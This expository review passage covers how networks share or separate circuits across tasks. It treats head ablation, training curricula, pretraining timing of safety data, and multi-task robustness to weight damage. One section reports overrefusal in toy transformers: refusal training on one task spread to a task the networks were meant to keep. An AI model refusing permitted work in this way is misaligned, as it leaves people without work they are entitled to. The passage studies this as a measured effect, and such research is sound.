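Sharing is harder when one task needs a piece of information that another must ignore. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, studied this conflict in an attention model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Let U, V and W be independent signals that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a, b and c be positive numbers. The two tasks are:

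| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (U, V, 0) | bV |
| B | (U, 0, W) | aU + cW |

Task A must ignore U, while task B needs it with weight a. The model multiplies its three inputs by weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so its average squared errors are

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²
error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)².

Training can satisfy both tasks on V and W by setting w₁ = b and w₂ = c. For U, task A needs a weight of 0 and task B needs a weight of a, so training minimises w₀² + (w₀ − a)² by setting w₀ = a/2. This leaves each task with an error of a²/4. If a = 2, for example, the weight is 1 and both errors equal 1.

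This result gives the total weight on U but not where the weight sits. The model has three attention heads, and each head contributes

o · v · tanh(q · k)

to the weight on a given input, where q, k, v and o are four trainable numbers. Only the sum of the three contributions affects the loss, so spreading the weight evenly across the heads would work as well as putting it all in one.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random values concentrates the required total in one head. When a head's four numbers are small, the gradient for each is roughly proportional to the product of the other three, so a head with a slight lead grows faster than the rest. It reaches the required total before the others have changed much, and the gradients that would make them grow then disappear. If the starting values are of order α, the contributions of the other heads stay at order α⁴ or below.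 The same happens for V and W, and each of the three heads is equally likely to end up with any given input.

The chance that the head carrying U carries neither V nor W is therefore (2/3) × (2/3) = 4/9. In that case, deleting the head sets w₀ to approximately zero and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. In the limit of very small starting values, the errors become

error on A: t² → 0
error on B: t² → (0 − 2t)² = 4t².

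Removing the head eliminates the error on task A but quadruples the error on task B. The total error doubles, from 2t² to 4t², which would explain why training kept the head even though it harmed task A.

The same equations cover the other arrangements. If the head also carries W but not V, deleting it still makes task A perfect, but the error on B rises to 4t² + c². If the head carries V, deleting it also removes the signal that task A needs. The error on A then becomes b², which is an improvement only if b is less than t. So even when a conflict is concentrated in one head, deleting that head may also remove useful information.

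The error calculations are easy to check by hand. The proof of concentration is longer, and Nguyen and colleagues developed it with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, though they report that they verified the results themselves. The model they analyse is also simpler than a real transformer in an important way, because its weight on U cannot depend on the task. The recurrent networks described above received a signal identifying each task, so they could treat the same input differently in each task and avoid such a compromise.

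Nguyen and colleagues also looked for heads whose removal improves real language models. They tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, coding and two language benchmarks. For each combination of model and benchmark, they

1. ablated every head on its own and kept the ten whose removal helped most;
2. tested every combination of up to three of these heads;
3. chose the best combination and measured its effect on examples that had played no part in the search.

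Accuracy improved in all 12 cases. The largest gain was for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, where removing at most three of its 576 heads raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on coding, and the remaining gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points. SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain on coding, for example, was only eight more correct answers out of 500.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that their theory does not identify the cause of these gains. The heads they removed may serve a competing task, or they may just work badly on the benchmark. One test would be to look for another task that gets worse without those heads, as task B does in the theory. Held and Yang, whose earlier work Nguyen and colleagues cite, found more direct signs of conflict in multilingual models, where removing heads involved in interference between languages could improve performance in a target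 language.

### Mixing in other data and other styles

Training on other data can also make a behaviour harder to detect. For example, mixing unrelated text into narrow fine-tuning data weakens the activation shift described in the previous section. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues also gave a language model information about this shift and had it work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. After asking the models a few questions, it identified at least the broad aim of training in 91% of cases.

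They then repeated the test on models trained on false facts mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. The investigating model's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the general topic without the details. But in one small Qwen model, some words related to the topic remained detectable even with two unrelated texts for every fine-tuning example.

Training on mixed data encourages the model to respond differently to different inputs, because a constant shift can raise the loss on unrelated text. But a weaker trace isn't enough to tell whether the false facts are now stored in parts of the network that other tasks use. The trace may also be weaker partly because the model learned the facts less well, since weaker learning accompanied weaker traces both when the data were mixed and when there were fewer fine-tuning examples.

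Joint training can also tie an ability to the style in which the model learned it. In an informal experiment, a language model with 120 billion parameters learned two tasks together, answering one in bold and the other in plain text, and was then asked to perform each in the opposite style. Accuracy carried over almost completely on simple table lookups and questions about recent facts, but much less on chess puzzles. This suggests that the model used largely the same ability in both styles for the simple tasks, but less so for chess. The chess task also differed in other ways, such as requiring longer answers, and the model increasingly ignored the instruction to change style as training continued.

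### What seems to decide the outcome

The best-supported explanation is that similar tasks share more of the network. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained 20 recurrent networks, each on five decision tasks at once, and compared the subspaces active when the network received each task's signal. Four tasks used largely the same subspace, although choosing among three options instead of two required an extra dimension. The fifth task presented its options one after another, so the network had to remember them, and its subspace was nearly at right angles to the others.

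A few related tasks can shape a shared representation even when the network is also learning many unrelated tasks. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* studied networks whose inputs depended on a few underlying variables. The networks learned general representations of those variables even when only a minority of the tasks were closely related to them.

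A network tends to separate conflicting tasks when it can tell them apart. *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning* applies this in a training rule for tasks learned one after another. The rule encourages activity that would disrupt an earlier task to use directions at right angles to those the earlier task uses, while letting similar tasks reuse existing motifs. A network that cannot tell the tasks apart, as in the two-task attention model, has to learn a compromise between them.

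Separation also requires spare capacity. In *The Multiple Subnetwork Hypothesis*, Renn, Sotnek and colleagues (2022) measured an image classifier's spare capacity by dividing its weights into five equal sets and training each set separately to recognise items of clothing. Four sets reached 90% accuracy and the fifth reached 92%, the same as a whole network trained on the task. Another network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 10% of its weights and clothing with a different 10%. It scored 97% on digits and 86% on clothing, compared with 97% and 88% for separate full networks.

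These tasks were simple, and Renn and colleagues imposed the division by blocking all other weights during training. The results show that a network can have room for separate tasks, but not that ordinary training would separate them. Dividing the network this way also prevents it from using what it learned on one task for another. When tasks share useful steps, training may favour sharing even if there is plenty of room. GPT-2 Medium, for example, has 384 attention heads but used mostly the same ones for the names and colours tasks.

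The starting weights probably also matter. In the two-task attention model, every head began with weights close to zero, and small random differences determined where each input ended up. A pretrained network already contains mechanisms that several new tasks can use, so fine-tuning may need to make only small, separate changes for each task. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from comparing different networks and tasks. A direct test would train the same tasks from both random and pretrained weights and measure their overlap with the same method.

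## Does the order in which tasks are learned change how they are stored?

In some small networks, the schedule for teaching two tasks affects whether they share a circuit, and therefore whether developers can suppress one without disturbing the other. Developers can mix tasks evenly throughout training, finish one before starting the next, or begin with mostly one and gradually add others. Researchers call a planned order or changing mixture of training data a curriculum.

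### Catastrophic forgetting

Ordinary networks tend to forget earlier tasks when they learn tasks strictly one after another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) trained a simple network on relationships along two social dimensions. When examples from both dimensions were interleaved, the network quickly reached 100% accuracy on test questions. When all the examples of one dimension came first, accuracy on that dimension declined steadily while the network learned the other. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports the same pattern in networks that learned categories. Performance on one group of items fell rapidly during training on the other, but not when the two groups were interleaved.

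Each gradient descent step uses only the current batch, so training on a second task can change parameters that the first task depends on. Interleaving the tasks prevents this because damage to either one soon raises the loss and is corrected. One task can therefore overwrite another only if they share parameters.

Training on tasks in blocks can also lead a network to store them separately if the network has some protection against forgetting. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) added a mechanism that learns which units to switch on for each task. More units became specific to one task under blocked training than interleaved training. But this network was designed to model human learning, and most language models have no such mechanism.

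A gradually changing mixture avoids strict blocks. The network can learn one task first without ever losing sight of the other.

### Copying the first or last symbol

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tested such a mixture on two conflicting tasks. The network reads four example strings of five symbols, each followed by an answer, and then a fifth string without one. The answer is always the first symbol of the string in some sequences and always the last in others. After examples such as "tabme: t", the right answer for "qzolf" is "q", but after "tabme: e" it is "f". The network has to infer the rule from the examples because nothing else in the input identifies the task.

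They trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer on one of two curricula:

- In the balanced curriculum, half the sequences used each rule throughout.
- In the imbalanced curriculum, 90% of the sequences used the copy-last rule for the first 10 passes through the data. This share then fell steadily to 50% over 80 passes and stayed there for another 30.

All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to apply both rules to new sequences with at least 90% accuracy, compared with only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one. The other 78 got about half the test answers right, as they would if they copied the first or last symbol at random. But their training loss kept falling, which indicates that they were memorising the training sequences.

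Fresh data did not solve this problem for balanced networks, even though a network cannot memorise sequences it sees only once. When Bruijns and colleagues generated new sequences for every pass, none of 20 balanced networks learned both rules, compared with 19 of 20 imbalanced ones. The imbalanced networks probably did better because they could learn in stages, while balanced networks had to learn both tasks at about the same time. Always copying the last symbol is right 90% of the time at first, so an imbalanced network can learn to copy before it learns when to copy something else.

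### One pathway or two

To find out where the tasks were stored, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second layer's attention heads with its average. They tested only networks that had learned both rules.

| Curriculum | Copy-first accuracy after ablation | Copy-last accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |

Ablation damaged both tasks in the balanced networks. The two accuracies after ablation add up to about 95%, so these networks probably still copied one end of the string but could no longer tell which end to copy. In the imbalanced networks, the same ablation eliminated one task and barely affected the other, which makes it a successful deliberate cut by the tests set out earlier.

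The imbalanced result may mean that the network learned to copy the last symbol by default and then added a mechanism in the second layer's attention for the exceptions, rather than learning two equal and independent circuits. A network that ignored the examples and always copied the last symbol would score 100% on copy-last and about 2% on copy-first, because the first and last of five symbols drawn at random from a set of 50 match one time in 50. The ablated networks scored almost exactly this. If the network did learn a default and an exception, removing the exception would be easy, but removing the default while keeping the exception might not be.

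Bruijns and colleagues used activation patching to get a more detailed picture. For each test sequence, they made an altered version whose examples followed the other rule. On these altered sequences, the network gave the original answer less than 4% of the time. They then restored one part of the second layer's computation from the original run and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. An attention head's keys help determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what information it collects from them.

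| Part restored | Balanced: copy-first | Balanced: copy-last | Imbalanced: copy-first | Imbalanced: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 100% | 99% | 81% | 39% |
| Attention values | 1% | 1% | 20% | 19% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MLP input | 0% | 0% | 55% | 89% |

In the balanced networks, the keys carried nearly all the information about which rule to follow. This is consistent with a single copying mechanism that attends to a different end of the string for each rule. The imbalanced networks relied mainly on attention for copy-first and on the MLP for copy-last, though each could support either task to some extent. Results varied widely between networks. For example, the 39% recovery for copy-last had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

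In the imbalanced networks, restoring both keys and values fully recovered copy-last, even though ablating the whole attention block had hardly affected it. Bruijns and colleagues explain that attention was sufficient for the task but not necessary, because the MLP already received the answer from the first layer. The imbalanced curriculum therefore produced separate main routes with some backup, rather than a fully partitioned representation.

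### Why refusal spread from one task to the other

Bruijns and colleagues next trained the networks to refuse one task and keep performing the other. They replaced the answers for the refused task with a refusal symbol and fine-tuned on a mixture of 90% refused-task examples and 10% kept-task examples. The imbalanced networks learned to refuse the chosen task and rarely refused the other. The balanced networks also refused the task they were supposed to keep, an error called overrefusal, whichever task they were trained to refuse.

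The networks' activations help explain the difference. Before fine-tuning, the final activations for the two tasks had a cosine close to 1 in balanced networks and close to 0 in imbalanced ones. Suppose a network scores refusal as w·h, where h is the final activation and w is a vector of trainable weights. If r is the activation on a refused example, one training step adds ηr to w. For activations of length 1, this raises the refusal score by

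η(r·r) = η on the refused task
η(r·k) = ηc on the kept task,

where k is the kept task's activation and c is the cosine between r and k. At c = 0.95, the kept task's refusal score rises 95% as much as the refused task's. At c = 0.05, it rises only 5% as much.

Training on the kept examples counteracts this change, but only weakly at first. The correction from each example is proportional to the probability that the network refuses it, which starts near zero and rises as the network begins to refuse kept examples wrongly. This would explain why overrefusal was temporary in the balanced networks, where accuracy on the kept task fell and then recovered as the two activations moved apart. The calculation only illustrates how refusal can spread, because real fine-tuning changes the earlier layers as well as w.

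Patching the fine-tuned networks showed that refusal used existing pathways. In balanced networks, inserting the attention keys from a refused sequence into a run on the other task triggered refusal, while changing the MLP had no effect. In imbalanced networks, keys, values and the MLP all contributed. These results support the claim that a shared circuit caused the overrefusal. They also show that fine-tuning can eventually suppress one behaviour selectively despite a shared circuit, if it includes enough examples of the behaviour to keep.

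The comparison leaves out the 78 balanced networks that never learned both rules. This was reasonable, since a network that cannot tell two tasks apart cannot refuse only one of them. But the 22 that succeeded may be unusual, and the result applies only to cases where balanced training works. Bruijns and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, network width and starting mixture, and balanced training worked reliably in a few of these settings.

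Two-layer networks with more specialised components overrefused less (correlation −0.70). In four-layer networks the correlation was only −0.21, so specialisation accounted for about 4% of the variation in overrefusal, compared with 49% in two-layer networks. Both figures combine the two curricula, so some of the correlation could reflect other differences between the curricula. Balanced networks occasionally developed specialised components, and those that did also overrefused less. These cases are the most useful because their curriculum was the same as for other balanced networks.

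### Rules in a synthetic language

The second experiment used artificial sentences about people, such as "This person is named Alice, lives in Sydney and works as a builder". Each sentence listed five features, and five rules restricted how features could combine, such as that anyone named Alice had to be a builder. Bruijns and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on a mixture of sentences that followed the rules, broke them or did not involve them.

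In the balanced curriculum, 40% of the sentences broke a rule at every point in training. In the imbalanced curriculum, the share rose from 5% to 80%, on a schedule that gave both groups of networks the same total amount of rule-breaking. Both groups then received further training without any rule-breaking sentences.

Afterwards, almost none of the sentences that the networks generated freely broke a rule, whichever curriculum they had followed. Bruijns and colleagues also gave them 250 prompts that set up a rule and stopped just before the answer, such as "This person is named Alice and works as a". The balanced networks gave substantially more probability to answers that broke the rule than the imbalanced ones did. These prompts had not appeared in training, so they tested whether the networks could apply a rule to a new sentence. Freely generated text may have hidden the difference because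 a network can produce familiar combinations of features without having learned the rule well. The imbalanced curriculum kept its advantage when the researchers increased the amount of data and raised the number of rules to as many as 40.

The curricula also changed where the networks processed the rules. To answer the prompt about Alice, a network has to carry information from the name to the end of the sentence, and the imbalanced networks did this mainly in the first layer. Blocking the first layer's attention from the final position to the name made the imbalanced networks break more rules and affected the balanced networks less. Neither group produced more ungrammatical answers as a result. The imbalanced networks were thus more reliable when prompted but easier to disrupt with a targeted ablation.

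### Separating order from proportion

In the copying experiment, the imbalanced curriculum changed the total amount of each task as well as the order. The average share of copy-last sequences was

(10 × 90% + 80 × 70% + 30 × 50%) / 120 = 67%,

so the networks saw about twice as much copy-last data as copy-first. Starting with copy-first gave equivalent results, which rules out the possibility that only one of the tasks makes a good starting point. But it does not separate order from proportion, since the networks then saw more copy-first data.

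Bruijns and colleagues also trained networks on constant mixtures of 15:85 and 85:15. All of these networks learned both rules, although more slowly, and overrefusal was again low. The mixture therefore does not have to change during training. They call this an implicit curriculum because the network tends to learn the more common task first. This is plausible, but every copying curriculum that worked reliably in the main setting contained more of one task than the other. A clearer test would move from 90:10 to 10:90, which would change the order but keep the totals equal.

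The language experiment does compare schedules with the same total number of rule-breaking sentences, and order still mattered. A control reversed the original schedule, starting with 80% rule-breaking sentences and ending with 5%. At the end of pretraining, these networks broke fewer rules than those trained in the original order, but after the final rule-following phase they broke more. They then did about as badly as networks that had seen 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout, while networks trained in the original order did about as well as those that had seen only 5% throughout. What a network learned early evidently affected how it responded to fine-tuning much later.

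An uneven mixture therefore does not always help. Either task could come first in the copying experiment, but the desired behaviour had to come first in the language experiment. The experiments also measured different things. One tested whether training could suppress a task without affecting another, while the other tested how well training could correct mistakes.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Even after a network had learned all of them, its activations represented some more strongly than others, depending partly on when it had learned each feature and how often that feature appeared in the data. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training on a difficult feature first narrows the gap in strength between it and an easier one, but that learning order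 does not fully explain the difference.

### Order in language models

The networks in these experiments are tiny, and language models learn far more than two tasks. Language models also learn tasks in a certain order during pretraining, even when developers do not plan one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026) tested models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks during pretraining, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The models learned copying early, then tasks such as changing text to capitals, and later translation and more complex tasks. The agreement between models fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each task against the model's own best score instead of a fixed level.

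They also found that tasks with similar internal representations tended to have similar learning curves. They represented each task by averaging activations over prompts the model answered correctly, then used these averages to predict how accuracy on an unseen combination of tasks would change over training. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation in most of the models.

Bruijns and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models store skills close together when they learn them at similar times. But the result is a correlation, and similar averages do not prove that two tasks share a circuit. Tasks that need the same steps may also become learnable at the same time. For instance, putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals shares the capitalizing step with every other task that ends in capitals. To show that timing itself causes sharing, researchers would have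 to change when a model learns a skill and then check whether its circuits change.

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, changed the order of examples within each input instead of the order of the training data. Their eight-layer transformers learned to raise a number a to the power x, raise another number b to the power of the result, and give the remainder after division by 59. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the first step gives 8 and the second gives 4. Some models saw examples of each simpler step followed by examples of the combined task in the same input. Others saw the same kinds of examples, but each input contained only one task.

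Lee and colleagues could read the intermediate values much more accurately from the activations of models trained with the simpler steps in the same input than from those of the other models. When each input had ten examples of each step and four of the combined task, a model learned the steps first and used them throughout. With four of each step and 16 of the combined task, it could solve the combined task from examples before it had learned the steps, and later used a mixture of both methods. A model may not use a value that can be read from its activations, but the models given ten examples of each step failed when those examples used the wrong numbers, which is better evidence that they relied on the steps.

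The order in which a language model learns facts can leave a trace in its activations that persists through later training on mixed data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on six similar sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could then tell from the model's activations whether a fact came from the first or last set, with over 90% accuracy. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on mixed data from the start left no such trace. They suggest that gradient descent puts little pressure on the model to erase a distinction that does not interfere with the task. These results do not show whether facts learned at different times are stored in separate circuits.

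The closest large-scale test of timing concerns safety training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They introduced safety data at the start of training, after 20% or after 60%, and used only ordinary safe text before that point. The safety data included examples of refusal and harmful material rewritten to explain the dangers. They trained another model only on safe text.

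Under ordinary text generation, models that started receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest once pretraining ended. Starting at 20% also gave the best protection after later fine-tuning on mathematics, which can weaken refusal even though it is unrelated to safety. Models that received safety data from the beginning had the clearest separation between safe and harmful text in their activations, but this did not make them the most robust in ordinary use. They did best with a generation method that uses learned warning tags to avoid harmful continuations.

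Models that started on safety data later also saw less of it. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. But an intermediate amount could be best, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. They also did not trace the circuits for refusal, so their results do not show whether starting later changed where the models stored refusal.

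## Does learning more tasks make a network harder to damage?

Multi-task training might protect a network against random damage to its weights. Daras, Gkalitsiou and colleagues made the main theoretical case for this in *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure* (2022). They took the idea from research suggesting that people who regularly speak two languages develop symptoms of dementia later. They proved that adding sufficiently different tasks to a simple linear network reduces the average effect of random noise in its weights, and they found a similar pattern in some language models.

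### How noise affects a shared representation

The network in the proof receives a vector x of d numbers. Each task i has a fixed vector c(i), and the correct answer is the dot product c(i)·x. The network first multiplies x by a matrix W, which reduces it to k numbers that all T tasks share. Each task then has its own "head", a vector γ(i) of k weights that turns the shared numbers into an answer:

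answer to task i = γ(i) · (Wx).

If k is smaller than T, the network usually cannot represent every task exactly. The best solution uses the k dimensions that capture the most of the task vectors' total squared length. They capture s₁² + … + s(k)², where s₁, s₂, … are the singular values, in decreasing order, of the matrix C whose columns are the task vectors.

Random damage adds a matrix N to W. Each entry of N is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². The effect on the average error follows in four steps:

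1. The answer to task i changes by γ(i)·(Nx).
2. If x has length 1, each entry of Nx has variance σ², so the change adds σ²|γ(i)|² to the expected squared error.
3. Daras and colleagues fix the scale of W by giving it perpendicular rows of length 1. |γ(i)|² then equals the squared length of the part of c(i) that the network captures, and the sum over all tasks is s₁² + … + s(k)².
4. Dividing by T gives the average:

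average error = noiseless error + σ² × (s₁² + … + s(k)²) / T.

They call the fraction that multiplies σ² the robustness slope, R. Each new task increases both the captured length and the number of tasks, T, so R falls only if the captured length grows more slowly than T.

### Two tasks against three

In the paper's example, the input has three numbers, the shared representation has only one (k = 1), and each task is to report a different input number. The task vectors are therefore (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

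With the first two tasks, an optimal W is (1, 1, 0)/√2 and both heads equal 1/√2. For both tasks, the network outputs half the sum of the first two inputs, or the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0). This vector's squared distance from either task vector is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Each squared head is also 0.50, so the average error is 0.50 + 0.50σ².

With all three tasks, W becomes (1, 1, 1)/√3 and each head shrinks to 1/√3. For every task, the network outputs a third of the sum of the inputs. The squared distance from each task vector is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67, and the average error is 0.67 + 0.33σ².

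| Noise variance σ² | Error with two tasks | Error with three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

The three-task network is worse at first but becomes better once σ² exceeds 1. This crossover depends on how the inputs are scaled. The noise term assumes an input of length 1, while the noiseless errors are averages over inputs whose three numbers each have variance 1. Using the variance-1 inputs for both terms triples the effect of the noise and moves the crossover to σ² = 1/3.

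On either scale, the average error at the crossover is 1, which is also the error of a network that always answers zero. This is not peculiar to the example. The noiseless error is the part of the task vectors that the network fails to capture, so it equals A − R, where A is their average squared length. The formula then becomes

average error = A − R + Rσ² = A + R(σ² − 1).

If two sets of tasks have the same A, the network with the lower slope does better only when σ² is above 1. At that point both networks have an error greater than A, so both do worse than answering zero every time. The theorem therefore explains why the lines cross, but in this idealised setting they cross only where neither network is useful. Evidence of a practical benefit has to come from experiments, where trained networks need not match the ideal solution and tasks may have vectors of different lengths.

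### Why similar tasks bring no gain

If every task has the same vector of length 1, one dimension captures all of them. The total squared length captured is T, so R = T/T = 1 however many tasks there are. The network has no competing demands to average, so the heads do not shrink.

Most real tasks lie between identical and perpendicular. Suppose k = 1 and every pair of unit-length task vectors has the same cosine c, which is zero or positive. The slope is then

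R = c + (1 − c)/T.

Going from two tasks to three lowers R from 0.50 to 0.33 when the cosine c is 0, but only from 0.90 to 0.87 when c is 0.8. In the second case, R never falls below 0.8, however many tasks are added. Daras and colleagues prove that with independent random tasks, each added task lowers the average error with high probability, provided that d is large enough (at least on the order of T³) and the noise is strong enough. When d is that large, the random task vectors are nearly perpendicular.

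The gain also depends on the network having too little space to capture every task completely. If k is at least as large as T, the network has enough space, and R is the tasks' average squared length. Adding another task of the same length then does not change R. The image classifiers of Renn and colleagues had more than enough capacity for two tasks, so this mechanism probably would not protect them.

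### Digits, photographs and newsgroup posts

To test the theory on real data, Daras and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Newsgroup20 (online discussion posts). They turned each dataset into several tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and dogs. For the photographs and posts, a pretrained network first converted each example into a vector. The researchers kept k at 4 and reduced the number of examples per task as they added tasks, so the total training data stayed the same.

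They then added noise to the shared linear layer and measured the squared error against the best task vectors. The networks had roughly the same error without noise, but those trained on more tasks had lower errors under strong noise on all three datasets. The measured slopes also fell as the number of tasks rose. As the theory predicts, the benefit was greater when tasks had no classes in common, such as 0 against 1 and 2 against 3, than when they overlapped. These experiments support the theorem's mechanism, but they added noise only to one linear layer, not to the networks that produced its inputs.

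### English and Greek in GPT-2

In the language-model experiments, Daras and colleagues damaged attention weights throughout GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They trained one version further on English and another on a mixture of English and Greek, using the same total amount of data for each. They chose Greek because its grammar, sounds and alphabet differ greatly from those of English.

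The bilingual model started out much worse. Its perplexity on English film reviews from IMDB was 76, compared with 36 for the English-only model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a score of 36 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely tokens. The paper also gives a perplexity of 89 for the bilingual model, but that is for OSCAR, a different collection of text, so it isn't comparable with the 36.

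When the researchers deleted up to 40% of the attention weights at random and tested both models on IMDB, the English-only model deteriorated faster, and the bilingual model eventually performed better. They found similar behaviour after correcting a mismatch in the length of the training texts. But other differences between the models weaken the comparison. The models divided text into tokens differently, which affects perplexity, and the paper's appendix says that the bilingual model's English training text came from news articles instead of Wikipedia.

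An English-Spanish model and an English-only model, both trained on Wikipedia, began with similar perplexities, without the large initial gap in the Greek comparison. The bilingual model again deteriorated more slowly when damaged, but its advantage was smaller than with Greek. This fits the theory, since Spanish is closer to English than Greek is, although the two comparisons also differed in other ways.

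The evidence from magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, is weaker. In the plotted results, the bilingual model withstood pruning better after eight passes through the data than after one. But this model started with a new vocabulary and needed training to become usable at all, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of a second language.

Daras and colleagues also fine-tuned the English-only and English-Greek models on tasks from GLUE, a set of English-language tests, and then deleted attention weights at random. Each cell below gives the English-only model's score first and the English-Greek model's score second.

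| Task | Intact | 20% deleted | 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.8% / 86.2% | 83.6% / 85.9% | 68.3% / 79.3% |
| QQP (paraphrased questions) | 87.6% / 84.3% | 80.4% / 78.6% | 63.2% / 65.5% |
| MRPC (paraphrased sentences) | 82.8% / 77.4% | 41.6% / 66.3% | 31.6% / 32.8% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 64.6% / 59.5% | 56.1% / 55.3% | 52.1% / 48.8% |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability, as a correlation) | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.33 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.06 |

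The bilingual model had a clear advantage on SST-2 and a small one on QQP at higher levels of damage. It never caught up on CoLA and did so only briefly on RTE.

The large gap on MRPC at 20% deletion is misleading. With heavier damage, the English-only model settled at 31.6%, apparently because it gave the same answer every time. Always giving the opposite answer would score 68.4%, which is more than the bilingual model's 66.3%. The result at 15% is more convincing, because the bilingual model still scored 73.0% while the English-only model had fallen to 61.9%.

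The bilingual model's advantage on SST-2 largely disappeared with random noise added to the weights instead of weights being deleted. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the English-only model scored 79.5% and the bilingual model 77.4%. The bilingual model moved slightly ahead only when both scored close to chance. On MRPC, the bilingual model did have an advantage under noise, scoring 71.1% against 49.4% at a standard deviation of 0.04. So the benefit varied with both the task and the type of damage, even though noise is the type the theorem describes.

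After fine-tuning, the sum of the squared weights in one attention layer was about 14% lower in the bilingual models. This resembles the shrinking heads in the theory, but it does not prove that smaller weights made the models more robust. Daras and colleagues note that stronger weight decay might give a single-task network some of this protection.

### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have repeated the bilingual comparison in a much larger model. The closest test is an older one from *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2021), which compared BERT, an English language model, with a version trained on 104 languages. The researchers removed attention heads at random and then fine-tuned both models on four GLUE tasks. With half the heads gone, both models lost about 2% of their original accuracy, so the additional languages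 neither helped nor hurt. However, the fine-tuning could have repaired some of the damage, and the GPT-2 models were not fine-tuned after they were damaged.

A different explanation for the GPT-2 results is that the bilingual model had learned English less well. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more tokens.

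They explain this with a linear network that learns one feature at a time. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the noiseless error by s², but makes the network more sensitive to noise. If the noise has variance v and the network has width d, the net change in error is at least

2dv × s − s².

When s is less than 2dv, learning the feature makes the damaged network worse. Springer and colleagues varied the amount of training, not the number of tasks, so their work does not contradict the theorem. But it does mean that the networks being compared should perform equally well before the damage. The English-Spanish experiment comes closer to meeting this condition than the English-Greek one.

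### Average damage and deliberate cuts

The theorem concerns the average error over all tasks, which can hide large differences between them. In the two-task example, W = (1, 0, 0) is just as good on average as the solution that shares the dimension equally. The first task then has an error of σ², while the second has an error of 1 regardless of the noise. Adding a third task in the same way lowers the slope of the average error from 1/2 to 1/3 but leaves the first task just as sensitive to noise.

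Compressing multilingual models causes similarly uneven damage. *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* (2022) found that compression only slightly lowered the average translation score but caused significant drops for under-represented languages. *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (2024) pruned BLOOM, a multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters, using sample text to decide which weights to remove. With English samples, perplexity rose by 9% on English, 130% on Urdu and 527% on Marathi. With Urdu samples, perplexity on Urdu rose by only 7%.

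Resistance to random noise also does not imply resistance to a deliberate cut. In the linear network, setting γ(1) to zero removes the first task completely and leaves every other task unchanged, however many tasks there are. The noise in the theorem affects the shared matrix W, while the cut removes γ(1), the one part that only the first task uses.

Several experiments on language models have compared targeted damage with random damage of the same size:

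- *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mixture of tasks. Switching off 10% of neurons, chosen because they were specific to a task, left an average accuracy of 76.0% on six classification tasks, compared with 84.8% for random neurons.
- *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damaged 2% of the components in two models. Random damage largely preserved coherent answers in a sample conversation, while targeted damage produced repetitive, minimal or off-topic ones.
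- *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that targeted damage to the attention keys in a model with a billion parameters cut the length of its answers by almost 90%. Random damage of matched size left the length unchanged.

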